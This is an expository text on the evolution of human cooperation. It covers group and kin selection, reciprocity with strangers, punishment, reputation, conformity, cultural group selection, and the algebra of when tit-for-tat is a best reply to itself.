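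The gain doesn't last if the groups keep growing without mixing. The cooperators' overall share peaks at about 59 per cent in the eighth generation. By then more than four fifths of the population belong to the first group, so the difference between the groups matters less, and defectors are still gaining within that group. By the eighteenth generation the cooperators' share is below 50 per cent, and it eventually falls to zero. If food or territory limits each group to 100 members, cooperators never gain, and their overall share is 48.7 per cent after one generation.

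Cooperation can last if something keeps renewing the differences between groups in their share of cooperators. Members might leave and form new groups in which cooperators tend to be together, as when relatives settle together. Forming groups of 100 at random wouldn't work, because almost all of them would have a similar share of cooperators. Cooperative groups might also replace others. In the model behind Nowak's rule, a group that reaches its maximum size can split in two, and another group then dies out. If groups have up to 100 members, selection favours cooperation only if the benefit is more than 5 times the cost when there are 25 groups, or more than twice the cost when there are 100. The rule assumes that selection is weak and that groups rarely split.

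Biologists have seen this kind of selection in bacteria. *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (Wilson and Wilson, 2008) describes a strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that makes a substance which holds the colony together as a floating mat, where it can reach oxygen. Making the substance uses energy, so bacteria that don't make it reproduce faster within the mat. As they spread, the mat weakens and eventually sinks. The producers survive in the population as a whole because mats with more of them last longer.

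### Wilson's war of motives

E. O. Wilson, one of the two Wilsons, used multilevel selection to explain the conflict people feel between selfish and altruistic impulses. In *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012) he wrote that "an unavoidable and perpetual war exists between honor, virtue, and duty" and their opposites. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Within a group, selfish individuals leave more offspring than altruists.
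2. Groups of altruists do better than groups of selfish individuals.
3. Both kinds of selection acted on human ancestors, and neither prevailed.
4. People therefore inherited both selfish and altruistic motives, which remain in unstable conflict.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Opposing selection pressures could also produce a population of two distinct types, as in the example of the two groups, or individuals who follow a single conditional rule without inner conflict. Kin selection and reciprocity could just as well produce conflicting motives, so such conflicts are not evidence for group selection in particular.

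Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, disputes the second and third steps. He argues that people who apply group selection to tribes, religions and empires are not describing natural selection. Genes make copies of themselves with random errors, and the errors that help copying accumulate over many generations. The Roman Empire succeeded by growing, not by producing copies of itself that varied at random, and its leaders deliberately designed many of its institutions. He thinks calling this group selection adds nothing to what historians already say.

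He objects to genetic group selection because a gene for sacrificing oneself for unrelated people would lose out within every group. He allows an exception if groups produce new groups faster than their members have babies, but he considers this unlikely. He also points out that people often help their group because they benefit too. A warrior who drives off attackers saves his own family along with the rest of the village, so ordinary individual selection can explain his behaviour.

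Pinker then proposes a test of whether selection shaped people to put the group first. If it did, they should make sacrifices spontaneously, as a bee does when it stings an intruder and dies. If it instead shaped them to look after themselves and their kin, reliable self-sacrifice should require pressure or deception. He thinks history favours the second prediction. In tribal warfare men prefer ambushes to pitched battles and often hang back, early states relied on slavery and coercion, and modern armies have used conscription and shot deserters. Soldiers who do risk their lives usually say they did it for the few men beside them, whom they regard as brothers.

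This is good evidence against the idea that humans resemble bees, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form of group selection. The cooperators in the two-group example give up a tenth of their base fitness, not their lives. In Wilson and Wilson's account, early humans prevented individuals from dominating their groups, which reduced differences in reproduction within groups and gave competition between groups more influence. They don't claim that selection between groups eliminated selfishness.

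### Whether kin selection and group selection are rivals

Part of the disagreement is about how to calculate the effects of selection. In the two-group example, the average cooperator is in a group with 68 per cent cooperators, and the average defector is in a group with 32 per cent. The difference, 0.36, measures how much more help cooperators receive than defectors, and it can replace r in Hamilton's rule. Multiplying it by the benefit of 5 gives 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1, so the rule correctly predicts that cooperators will increase. It also gives the correct size of the increase. Multiplying the surplus of 0.8 by the shares of the two types (0.5 × 0.5) and dividing by the average fitness of 12 gives a rise of 1.7 percentage points.

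The cooperators in this calculation need not belong to one family. Hamilton adopted this broader view of relatedness in 1975, after the population geneticist George Price devised an equation that separates change within groups from change between them. Wilson and Wilson conclude that kin selection and group selection are largely two descriptions of the same process. When relatives live together, groups differ more from one another, which strengthens selection between groups.

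If the two descriptions always predict the same outcome, no experiment can decide between them, but biologists still disagree about which is more useful. In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued that kin selection theory was unnecessary for explaining insect colonies, and 137 biologists signed a reply defending it. Wilson and Wilson insist that there is also a factual question about whether groups of people who are not close relatives ever differed enough, and competed enough, to shape human behaviour. The equivalence cannot settle this, because someone who prefers Hamilton's rule would still have to find out how large r was in ancestral groups.

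### Generosity to strangers

People also cooperate with strangers they don't expect to meet again, as some players did in the one-round prisoner's dilemma experiments. Relatedness and repayment don't seem to explain this.

One answer is that people evolved in conditions where such encounters were rare. According to this mismatch hypothesis, human ancestors lived in small groups and usually met the same people again, so a tendency to treat every partner as a possible long-term partner did them little harm. Anonymous laboratory experiments trigger the same tendency in people today, even though it no longer benefits them.

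Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, showed that generosity can evolve even when one-round encounters are not rare. Someone who meets a stranger cannot be certain whether they will meet again. Mistakenly cooperating in a single encounter loses c once, but mistakenly defecting at the start of what would have been a long relationship can forfeit all the gains from later cooperation.

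The second mistake can lose a player far more. Suppose cooperating gives the partner 3 points and takes 1 from the cooperator, and a repeated relationship lasts ten rounds. A player who cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner earns 20 points, while one who always defects earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Compared with cooperating, defecting therefore earns 17 points less if the relationship is repeated and 1 point more if it is not. Even if the chance of meeting again is only 16 per cent, cooperating earns 1.9 points more on average.

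Delton and colleagues tested this in simulations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation the agents formed pairs, some for one round and others for repeated play. Each agent received an imperfect clue about which kind of game it was in, and then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. In the first set of simulations, the agents drew the best possible conclusion from the clue, and natural selection determined how often they cooperated after concluding that the game probably had one round. At the start, they almost never cooperated in that case.

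With the payoffs above, and half of all pairs playing repeatedly, agents who concluded that they were in a one-round game were wrong 16 per cent of the time. They evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the games they believed had one round if repeated games averaged 5 rounds, and in 96 per cent if they averaged 10. With better clues, the agents were wrong only 7 per cent of the time, but they still cooperated in 47 per cent of the games they believed had one round if repeated games averaged 10 rounds.

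In a second set of simulations, selection could instead change how much evidence agents needed before they concluded that a game would be repeated. With the same payoffs, they evolved to cooperate in about 60 per cent of one-round games and to defect in only 1 per cent of repeated games. Agents with less accurate beliefs left more offspring because most of their mistakes reduced their payoffs only slightly.

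These simulations explain why people might be generous to strangers without expecting anything in return. But the agents in them have only two strategies, and tit-for-tat does well whenever a repeated partner also plays it. Matthew Zefferman objected in 2014 that repeated games have many equilibria, so it is not always best to start by cooperating. Where partners usually defect, an agent that expects to meet its partner again gains nothing by cooperating first.

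The mismatch hypothesis has a different problem, which is that experienced players cooperate less in short games than in long ones. If people couldn't respond to the fact that a game has one round, they would cooperate equally in both. Any inherited tendency to cooperate with strangers must therefore leave people able to adjust to the situation.

Competition between groups is another possible explanation for cooperation. If groups with many cooperators displaced groups with fewer, selection could have favoured helping other members even when they would never repay it. The usual objection is that people move between groups, which soon makes the groups too genetically similar for competition between them to have much effect.

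### Why repetition and group competition may need each other

In 2024 Efferson and colleagues, including Fehr and Fischbacher from the Zurich public goods experiment, compared these explanations in a large set of simulations. Each population had 40 groups of 24 individuals, who played a game in pairs. The first player could transfer any part of an endowment to the second, and the transfer doubled in value. The second could then transfer any part of their own endowment back, and this also doubled. A strategy consisted of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's latest transfer.

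Some rules escalate, meaning a player gives more than they just received, if possible. Two escalating players end up giving everything. Other rules de-escalate, and two players who follow them end up giving nothing. Efferson and colleagues also allowed "ambiguous" rules, under which players answer small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. For example, a player might give a fifth of their endowment if the partner gives nothing, four fifths if the partner gives everything, and amounts in between for other gifts. Two players with this rule end up giving half.

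These ambiguous rules made cooperation collapse when repetition was the only mechanism. Escalating players with generous opening transfers often took over at first. But once everyone gives everything, strong and weak escalators behave alike, so selection hardly distinguishes between them and their rules drift at random. Some rules become too forgiving, making up for so much of a partner's shortfall that the partner gains by giving less. Ambiguous players then spread, and de-escalating players later replace them. Cooperation persisted only if the simulations excluded ambiguous rules, and raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference.

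Group competition alone worked only when few individuals could migrate (8 of the 24 in each group per generation, instead of 16), the richer group was very likely to win, and migration happened before the game. If individuals migrated after playing, they took the gains from cooperation with them, and a cooperative group had little advantage when it faced a rival.

When the simulations combined repeated play within groups with competition between them, cooperation within groups evolved under a much wider range of conditions. The level of cooperation often far exceeded the sum of the levels the two mechanisms produced separately. Repetition made high levels of giving possible, but drift and ambiguous players kept undermining them. Competition counteracted this, because groups of escalating players earned more and tended to defeat groups where cooperation had begun to decline. This didn't require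 large differences between groups, which accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies.

Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, had already reached a similar result with a public goods game. A conditional strategy came to dominate their simulations. Others in its group could not exploit it, which protected it within the group, and it reached full contributions when its partners contributed, which helped its group defeat other groups.

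Efferson and colleagues then compared their predictions with how people behave. They ran a one-round version of the game in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea with farmers from two groups, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who lived about 30 kilometres apart. Nobody could remember any hostility between the groups. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for a labourer, and knew the partner's group but not who the partner was. Second players stated how much they would return for each possible transfer.

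First players gave more to members of their own group, with the odds of a larger transfer about six times as high as with an outsider. Second players returned more when they received more, whichever group the partner belonged to, but they tended to escalate with members of their own group and de-escalate with outsiders. In the simulations, only the combination of repetition and group competition regularly produced this pattern.

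The experiment fits the combined explanation but is weak evidence for it, because it covered two groups in one region and people could have learned from their elders to be generous to their own group and cautious with outsiders. The simulations are more informative about the theory. They show that the success of reciprocity in models where players can only cooperate or defect doesn't automatically extend to situations where they can give slightly less. But they model which strategies survive over many generations, so they don't contradict the laboratory evidence that people cooperate in repeated games.

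### Loyalty and hostility

Competition between groups favours help that strengthens one's own group, which may include help in harming other groups. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled this possibility in 2007 with individuals who were either altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Both altruism and hostility put individuals at a disadvantage, because others in the group could exploit altruists, and hostile individuals gave up profitable dealings with outsiders and risked death in war.

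Choi and Bowles simulated the evolution of two traits, hostility to outsiders and willingness to fight for one's own group. Neither trait could normally spread alone. But hostility led to wars, and groups with many members who had both traits tended to win them. Choi and Bowles called this combination "parochial altruism". The simulated populations tended towards either mostly selfish, tolerant individuals and little war, or mostly parochial altruists and frequent war.

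Pinker objects to Wilson's list of virtues, writing that if virtue meant making sacrifices so that one's own group could defeat others, fascism would be the highest ideal. His objection also applies to Choi and Bowles's model. People can help individuals without helping any group to win, and selection in the model does not directly favour that kind of kindness.

Group competition doesn't always require hostility, however. In the simulations by Efferson and colleagues, agents evolved to be ungenerous towards outsiders but still returned part of what they received. The Ngenika and Perepka likewise gave less to outsiders, but still gave them something. Experiments that only measure how much people give to each group can't always distinguish favouring one's own group from wanting to harm another.

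Romano and colleagues argued in 2025 that reciprocity evolves more readily where exploitation is likely. This makes sense because a conditional rule is useful only if partners differ. If everyone cooperates, a tit-for-tat player earns the same as an unconditional cooperator, so selection does not preserve the ability to retaliate. If some partners defect, the unconditional cooperator loses c in every round with them, while the tit-for-tat player loses it only in the first.

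## How norms, punishment and reputation extend cooperation beyond pairs

Tit-for-tat works in a pair because a player who retaliates withholds help only from the defector. Members of a larger group who share a common pot can't target defectors this way, yet people pay taxes and fight wars alongside thousands of others.

### Why reciprocity weakens in groups

In the earlier public goods game, three players each put 10 coins into a pot that doubles, and a fourth gives nothing. In the next round one of the givers, Anna, retaliates by keeping her coins. The pot before doubling falls from 30 coins to 20, and each player's share falls from 15 to 10.

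| | Before Anna retaliates | After Anna retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **Free rider** | 25 | 20 |
| **Anna** | 15 | 20 |
| **Each of the other two givers** | 15 | 10 |

When Anna stops giving in response to a free rider, the free rider loses 5 coins, but so does each of the two players who did nothing wrong. Anna gains 5, so the others can't tell whether she is retaliating or has become a free rider herself. If they respond as she did, they stop giving too. *Culture, evolution and the puzzle of human cooperation* (Henrich and Henrich, 2006) describes this breakdown as the reason reciprocity alone rarely sustains cooperation in large groups.

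Accidents make the problem worse. Suppose people give only if everyone else gave in the previous round, and each person accidentally fails to give in 5 per cent of rounds. A pair can expect its first accident after about ten rounds, and a group of ten after two or three. In a group of 100, someone will almost certainly fail to give in the first round.

A more tolerant rule survives accidents, but it also lets members exploit it. If ten people each give as long as at least eight of the other nine gave in the last round, the group keeps giving after one person fails to give by accident. But one member can free-ride permanently, because each of the nine givers still sees eight others giving.

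Reciprocity is also harder to establish in groups than in pairs. If a fifth of the population follows the strict rule and people meet at random, a reciprocator has a one in five chance of being paired with another. In a group of ten, the chance that the other nine members are all reciprocators is about one in two million.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, analysed this problem in 1988. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) summarises their result: selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives. *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016) softens this conclusion. It reports that modest relatedness is enough for reciprocity to get started if people cooperate whenever a small fraction of the group has done so, though high relatedness is still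 needed if they cooperate only when nearly everyone else has.

### Punishing free riders directly

If players can penalise a free rider individually, they don't have to punish the cooperators too. In the example, the free rider gained 5 coins by keeping his 10, so a fine of 6 would make giving his better choice.

In an experiment with 240 students, published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would pay to impose such fines. The students played in groups of four with 20 units each, and the pot paid the same return as in the Zurich experiment. They played six rounds with punishment and six without. Each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the person punished. No two students were grouped together more than once, so a punisher could not profit if a free rider later contributed more.

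Even so, 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once. In about three quarters of the punishments, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Contributions rose from round to round when punishment was allowed and fell when it wasn't. In the last round without punishment, nearly six in ten students gave nothing, whereas in the last round with it, more than three quarters gave at least 15 units.

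Punishers, however, use up their own resources, while the whole group benefits when a free rider starts to contribute. People who contribute but leave the punishing to others, known as second-order free riders, therefore do better than punishers. If they replace the punishers, nobody punishes and ordinary free riding returns. Punishing the non-punishers raises the same problem, because it also uses up resources and people can leave it to others.

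In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) showed how this problem shrinks as defectors become rarer. In their model, cooperating lowers a person's payoff in every round, however few defectors there are, while punishing lowers it only when someone defects. If punishing one person lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 unit, a punisher who faces 20 defectors loses 20 units, but one who faces a single defector loses 1. Once nearly everyone cooperates, punishers are hardly worse off than second-order free riders, so even a weak force, in this model competition between groups, can keep punishment common.

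Punishment can also use up the gains from the cooperation it encourages. In 2008 Anna Dreber, with Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak, had people play repeated games in pairs, in which each player could cooperate, defect or pay to punish the other. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who earned most seldom used it. Players in a repeated pair can stop cooperating with a defector, so this result is weaker evidence about groups, where that response also harms the members who cooperated.

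### Refusing help to people with a bad reputation

A less burdensome way to penalise free riders is to refuse them help on other occasions. Someone who shirked when the village dug its well may later want help with his roof. Neighbours who turn him down save an afternoon's work, so none of them gains by leaving it to others to refuse. Karthik Panchanathan and Boyd showed in 2004 that this can sustain contributions to a common good without creating second-order free riders, provided that turning a shirker down doesn't damage one's own reputation.

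In what biologists call indirect reciprocity, people decide whether to help someone based on that person's reputation for how they treat others. Henrich and Henrich explain that this can resist defectors if the probability of knowing someone's reputation exceeds c/b, where c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, people must know the other person's reputation more than a third of the time.

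The best-known early model, by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1998, used a rule called image scoring. Each person has a score, which rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse. Others help only those whose score is high enough.

This rule works badly when someone has good reason to refuse. Suppose Ben never helps anyone and Carla turns him down. Her score falls, so Dan, who looks only at scores, refuses to help her. She saved 1 by refusing Ben but lost the 3 that Dan's help was worth. She would have done better to help Ben despite his record, and if everyone did the same, defectors would get as much help as cooperators.

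The economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule that avoids this in 1986. Under his "standing" rule, people lose their good standing if they refuse someone who deserves help, but not if they refuse someone who doesn't. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 combinations of a simple rule for assigning reputations and a rule for acting on them. Only eight of them, now called the "leading eight", kept cooperation both high and stable. All eight assign reputations as follows:

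| | The recipient is good | The recipient is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The donor helps** | The donor becomes or stays good | The rules differ |
| **The donor refuses** | The donor becomes or stays bad | A good donor stays good; for a bad donor, the rules differ |

The rules differ in three cases: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who does the same, and a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. Each case has two possible verdicts, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

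People may not judge one another this carefully. In an experiment published in 2001 by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, players tended to penalise those who had refused to help a known non-giver, which fits image scoring better than standing. To apply the standing rule, players would have had to remember whom each person had refused and how the person refused had behaved before.

The analysis of the leading eight also assumed that everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. Suppose instead that Dan wrongly believes Ben is good. When Carla refuses to help Ben, Dan decides that she is bad and refuses to help her. Eve, who knows that Carla was justified, decides that Dan is bad. One mistaken belief has produced two more disagreements, and each can produce others. Christian Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that most of the leading eight are no longer stable when people form private opinions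 and sometimes misperceive what others do. Even where one of these rules evolves, frequent errors can reduce cooperation considerably.

Gossip can bring people's opinions of someone back into agreement if they know how to treat conflicting reports. In an example from Henrich and Henrich, someone who wants to know what Tom is like gathers that five acquaintances would rate him 73, 75, 79, 85 and 0 out of 100. The 0 comes from a person who misunderstood something Tom did. The average of all five is 62, but dropping the highest and lowest ratings gives 76, close to the 77 that Tom deserves.

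Reputation also gives people a reason to be generous when others are watching and selfish when they aren't. Henrich and Henrich studied Chaldeans, a community of Iraqi immigrants in Detroit, whose men argue over who will pay for everyone's dinner at a restaurant. The men sincerely believe they are just being generous, but everyone knows who paid. Members of a charity, by contrast, can enjoy its good name while leaving the work to others, because outsiders don't see who does it.

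### Copying the successful and the majority

Ignoring the odd opinion about Tom is a small example of conformity, the tendency to adopt what most people nearby think or do. People also copy those who seem successful. Both habits save them from having to work everything out for themselves, and both are forms of cultural transmission, in which people learn behaviour from others by imitation or teaching.

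Copying successful people doesn't favour cooperation in a public goods game, because free riders earn more. Conformity favours it only if most people already cooperate. Henrich and Boyd combined the two habits in a model where p is the share of people who cooperate, D is the earnings of cooperators minus those of defectors, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the weight people give to conformity. The change in p from one round of learning to the next is

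p(1 − p)[(1 − α)D + α(2p − 1)].

The first term in the brackets is the effect of copying success. The second is the effect of conformity, which is positive when more than half the group cooperates. Without punishment, D is −1, so when nearly everyone cooperates the terms in the brackets add up to about 2α − 1. Cooperation therefore survives only if α is more than one half. Henrich and Boyd consider such a high α implausible, because people who gave conformity so much weight would never abandon a common practice, however harmful, and no improvement could spread.

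The same equation gives a very different threshold for punishment. When nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, punishers earn less than non-punishers only because they occasionally punish mistakes. Conformity can then keep punishment common if α exceeds roughly the error rate multiplied by the cost of punishing and divided by the cost of being punished. If people err 5 per cent of the time and each unit spent on punishment takes three from the person punished, α need only be about 0.017. With enough punishers, defectors earn less than cooperators, so copying successful people also favours cooperation. These thresholds are only approximate, because the model scales earnings separately for cooperation and for punishment.

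If conformity is too weak even for this, it may still sustain the punishment of people who fail to punish. This is needed only when one person mistakenly fails to cooperate and another then fails to punish them, which happens about once in 400 opportunities at the same error rate. Real people may not punish those who fail to punish, but the model requires only a finite number of levels of punishment, whereas earlier models assumed an endless series.

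Conformity also keeps groups different from one another. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another have some inherited trait, and the two equally large groups exchange a tenth of their members in each generation. The gap of 80 percentage points shrinks by a fifth each generation and is below 9 points after ten. Suppose instead that the trait is a custom, and after each exchange everyone asks three random members of their present group and does what most of them do. The exchange reduces the share in the first group from 90 to 82 per cent, but conformity then raises it to 91. Over time the shares in the two groups settle at about 94 and 6 per cent.

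Researchers measure such differences with a statistic called FST, the proportion of a trait's variation that lies between groups. In the example, FST starts at 0.64 and after ten generations falls to less than 0.01 for the inherited trait but rises to 0.78 for the custom. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared neighbouring countries and found an average FST of about 0.08 for culture and 0.005 for genes. Competition between large groups therefore has much more cultural than genetic variation to act on.

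### Norms that benefit nobody

Boyd and Richerson concluded in 1992 that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, including one that helps nobody, because the condition for stable punishment doesn't depend on the behaviour's benefit. If each of 50 people loses 2 units by following a rule and 5 by being punished for breaking it, each does better to obey. The group would be 100 units better off without the rule, but nobody gains by being the first to break it, and the enforcers seldom have to punish anyone.

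Henrich and Henrich think this explains why anthropologists have recorded so many useless or harmful norms. They say a group might adopt norms such as a ban on eating snakes, the cutting of girls' genitals or joint raids on neighbours. Raids require a good deal of cooperation, so the methods that make people contribute to a common well can also make them take part in violence, or keep silent about it.

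Letting people punish each other doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a public goods game in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each token a player spent on punishment took three from the person punished. In some cities, players often punished others who had contributed as much as they had or more, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 5.7 of 20 tokens in Athens, where antisocial punishment was common, to 18 in Boston, where it was rare.

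Some of these punishers may have been taking revenge for earlier fines, and others may have resented people whose generosity made them look bad. Antisocial punishment was more common where people more readily excused tax evasion and where the rule of law was weak. The participants were students, so each city's figure may not represent its whole population. But they all played the same game with the same options, and they differed in what they used punishment for.

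*The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* combines data from several cross-cultural studies and provides similar evidence. Societies whose members cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma disapproved more strongly of people who overused a shared resource. They also preferred to deal with offenders through gossip instead of physical confrontation. But how highly a society valued unselfishness made no difference to how much its members cooperated.

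### Competition between groups with different norms

If punishment can stabilise almost any norm, something else must explain why so many norms are cooperative. One answer is cultural group selection, in which norms and institutions spread because groups that have them outlast other groups, attract their members or are copied by them. A group might conquer its neighbours, feed more children who grow up with its customs, or seem prosperous enough that outsiders imitate it.

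The Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, are a standard example. They lived in similar environments with the same technology, but had different customs about cattle, marriage and kinship. The Nuer could gather larger forces for raids, and during the nineteenth century they roughly quadrupled their territory by taking land from the Dinka. Many Dinka joined them and became Nuer, so Nuer customs spread much further than the genes of the original Nuer.

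Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested a more general prediction. If competition between culturally different groups shapes norms, people should feel more obliged to help those who share their culture than those who don't. The researchers interviewed 793 herders in northern Kenya from nine clans and four ethnic groups, the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana. These groups compete for pasture and water and raid one another's cattle.

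Participants agreed or disagreed with 49 statements about norms, and their answers gave an FST for each pair of groups. FST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between different ethnic groups. Participants also heard 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and judged whether that person had acted rightly. Each participant heard about strangers from only one kind of group, such as another clan or another ethnic group.

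The more two groups differed in culture, the less their members thought they should cooperate with each other. An increase in FST, the measure of cultural difference, from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability that someone would endorse the cooperative act. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect. Geographic distance had no significant effect once the model included cultural difference, which counts against the idea that people simply cooperate with neighbours they might know.

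That last result is less secure than it sounds, because cultural difference and distance had a correlation of 0.93, so a statistical model can't easily separate their effects. The study measured what people considered right, which may differ from what they do. The causation could also run the other way, since groups already at peace can trade, intermarry and copy each other's customs. Handley and Mathew report an exception. The Rendille approved of cooperating with the Samburu more than with another Rendille clan, probably because they are few and militarily weak and need the Samburu as friends.

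Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, question whether a high FST always favours behaviour that benefits the group. It does in the standard models, where each act of help has a fixed cost and benefit. But if a village needs a few people to clear snow and gains little from any more, it does best with a mixture of workers and shirkers. Sorting workers into some villages and shirkers into others could then make everyone worse off. Cultural difference may even favour generosity to outsiders if they have goods that one's own group lacks.

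### Learning the local rules

If groups enforced norms for thousands of years, those norms would have influenced genetic selection. People who broke them lost allies, mates or even their lives, so selection would have favoured people who quickly noticed what others expected of them. But norms varied between groups and changed faster than genes, so a gene for following one norm would soon have been useless. According to this account, people instead evolved a general ability to learn local norms, along with emotions such as shame at breaking them and anger at those who do. Chudek and Henrich call this norm psychology.

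Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues reported in 2008 that three-year-olds who had watched an adult play a new game protested when a puppet played it differently. The puppet's mistake did the children no harm, and nobody had told them to enforce the rules.

Norm psychology is an alternative to the mismatch hypothesis for explaining why people help strangers they will never meet again. In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, an early version of his objection to Delton and colleagues, Zefferman (2013) argues that people who adopted their group's habit, cooperative or not, would have done better than people who always started by cooperating. When he reran Delton and colleagues' simulations with the same 750 combinations of settings but more strategies, cooperation in one-round games could virtually disappear.

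If people bring local norms into the laboratory, their behaviour there should vary between societies, and it does. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The average offer was 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon in largely independent families, and 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews and divide each catch by strict rules. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the recipient under an obligation.

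Offers were higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where their livelihoods depended more on cooperation with people outside the family. Age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation. In later experiments, Henrich and colleagues found that people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers, as one would expect if large groups depend more on punishment.

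Differences in behaviour don't always reflect differences in norms. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described the Ik of Uganda in 1972 as a people with a culture of selfishness. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, point out that he had visited during a severe famine. When they asked Ik participants to divide money with someone who could not refuse, the participants gave away about the average amount for people around the world. The Ik also have customs that encourage sharing, though Turnbull saw little sharing while food was so scarce.

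### Doubts about cultural group selection

Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) argue that if culturally transmitted rules organise human cooperation, no existing alternative to cultural group selection is likely to explain that cooperation completely. Their critics object that rules could be important even if competition between groups didn't select them.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that punishment can evolve without competition between groups. In earlier models, punishers punished every free rider, free riders never reformed, and each agent belonged to only one group. In their simulations, agents could punish only some of the time, punished agents could start cooperating, and each agent belonged to several overlapping groups. Punishers then lost less by punishing and gained more from the free riders they reformed, and selection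 between individuals was enough for both punishment and cooperation to evolve. These assumptions are plausible for small communities where people deal with each other repeatedly. They fit less well with Fehr and Gächter's students, who punished people they would never meet again, although a mismatch between the experiment and ancestral conditions could explain that.

Another objection is that people may choose norms for their own benefit. Elders negotiate, leaders make rules that suit themselves, and neighbours agree to share a well because they all need water. Handley and Mathew reply that self-interest can't easily explain raiding. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. The elders know this and periodically try to negotiate peace, yet the norms still promote raids on other ethnic groups and forbid them against nearly a million fellow Turkana. But a successful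 raider comes home with cattle, so some individuals gain from the norm even if the region as a whole would be better off without it.

The speed of the process is also in doubt. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated from records of warfare in New Guinea that between 2 and 31 per cent of local groups died out or dispersed each generation. At such rates, a norm would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a region by one group replacing another. That is fast enough to explain the slow growth of human societies since the invention of farming, but not changes within a lifetime. Norms can spread much faster if people copy successful neighbours. But people who adopt a foreign custom because it seems to work are choosing it deliberately, which makes the process resemble the planned reform that Pinker says is not natural selection.

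## How tit-for-tat works and what the tournaments showed

In a two-player game, one player can penalise the other for defecting without fines or gossip, and tit-for-tat does this by remembering only the other player's last move. Simple algebra shows when selfish players who all use tit-for-tat have no reason to switch strategies. Algebra is less useful for predicting how tit-for-tat fares against a variety of opponents, which Robert Axelrod investigated with computer tournaments.

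### When tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself

Suppose your partner plays tit-for-tat and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. If you always cooperate, you both earn 3 a round. Could you earn more by defecting?

A tit-for-tat partner's next move depends only on your last one, so all that matters at any point is whether your partner is about to cooperate or defect. If defecting is your best move when your partner is about to cooperate, it is your best move every time this happens. When your partner is about to retaliate, you can either keep defecting forever or cooperate once, which restores your partner's cooperation, and then defect again. If neither plan beats steady cooperation, no other plan does.

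Permanent defection earns the same against tit-for-tat as against grim, the strategy that never forgives, so with these payoffs it stops paying once w, the continuation probability, reaches one half. In general, you gain T − R in the first round and lose R − P in each of the expected w/(1 − w) later rounds, so permanent defection doesn't pay if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If you alternate, you gain T − R, or 2 points, in the first round and lose R − S, or 3 points, in the second, when you cooperate while your partner retaliates. The pattern then repeats. The second round happens with probability w, so alternating doesn't pay if 3w is at least 2, or in general if

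w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself when both conditions hold. With these payoffs, w must be at least two thirds, so the expected length of the game must be at least three rounds. The table shows your expected total payoff against a tit-for-tat player.

| w | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| **0.6** | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
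| **0.9** | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

When w is 0.6, permanent defection against tit-for-tat no longer beats cooperation, but alternating between defection and cooperation still does. Grim needs a w of only one half, because a player who defects against it can never regain its cooperation and exploit it again. Forgiveness therefore makes tit-for-tat slightly harder to sustain. In the donation game, T − R equals c, and T − P and R − S each equal b, so both conditions reduce to w ≥ c/b. This matches Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity except when w = c/b.

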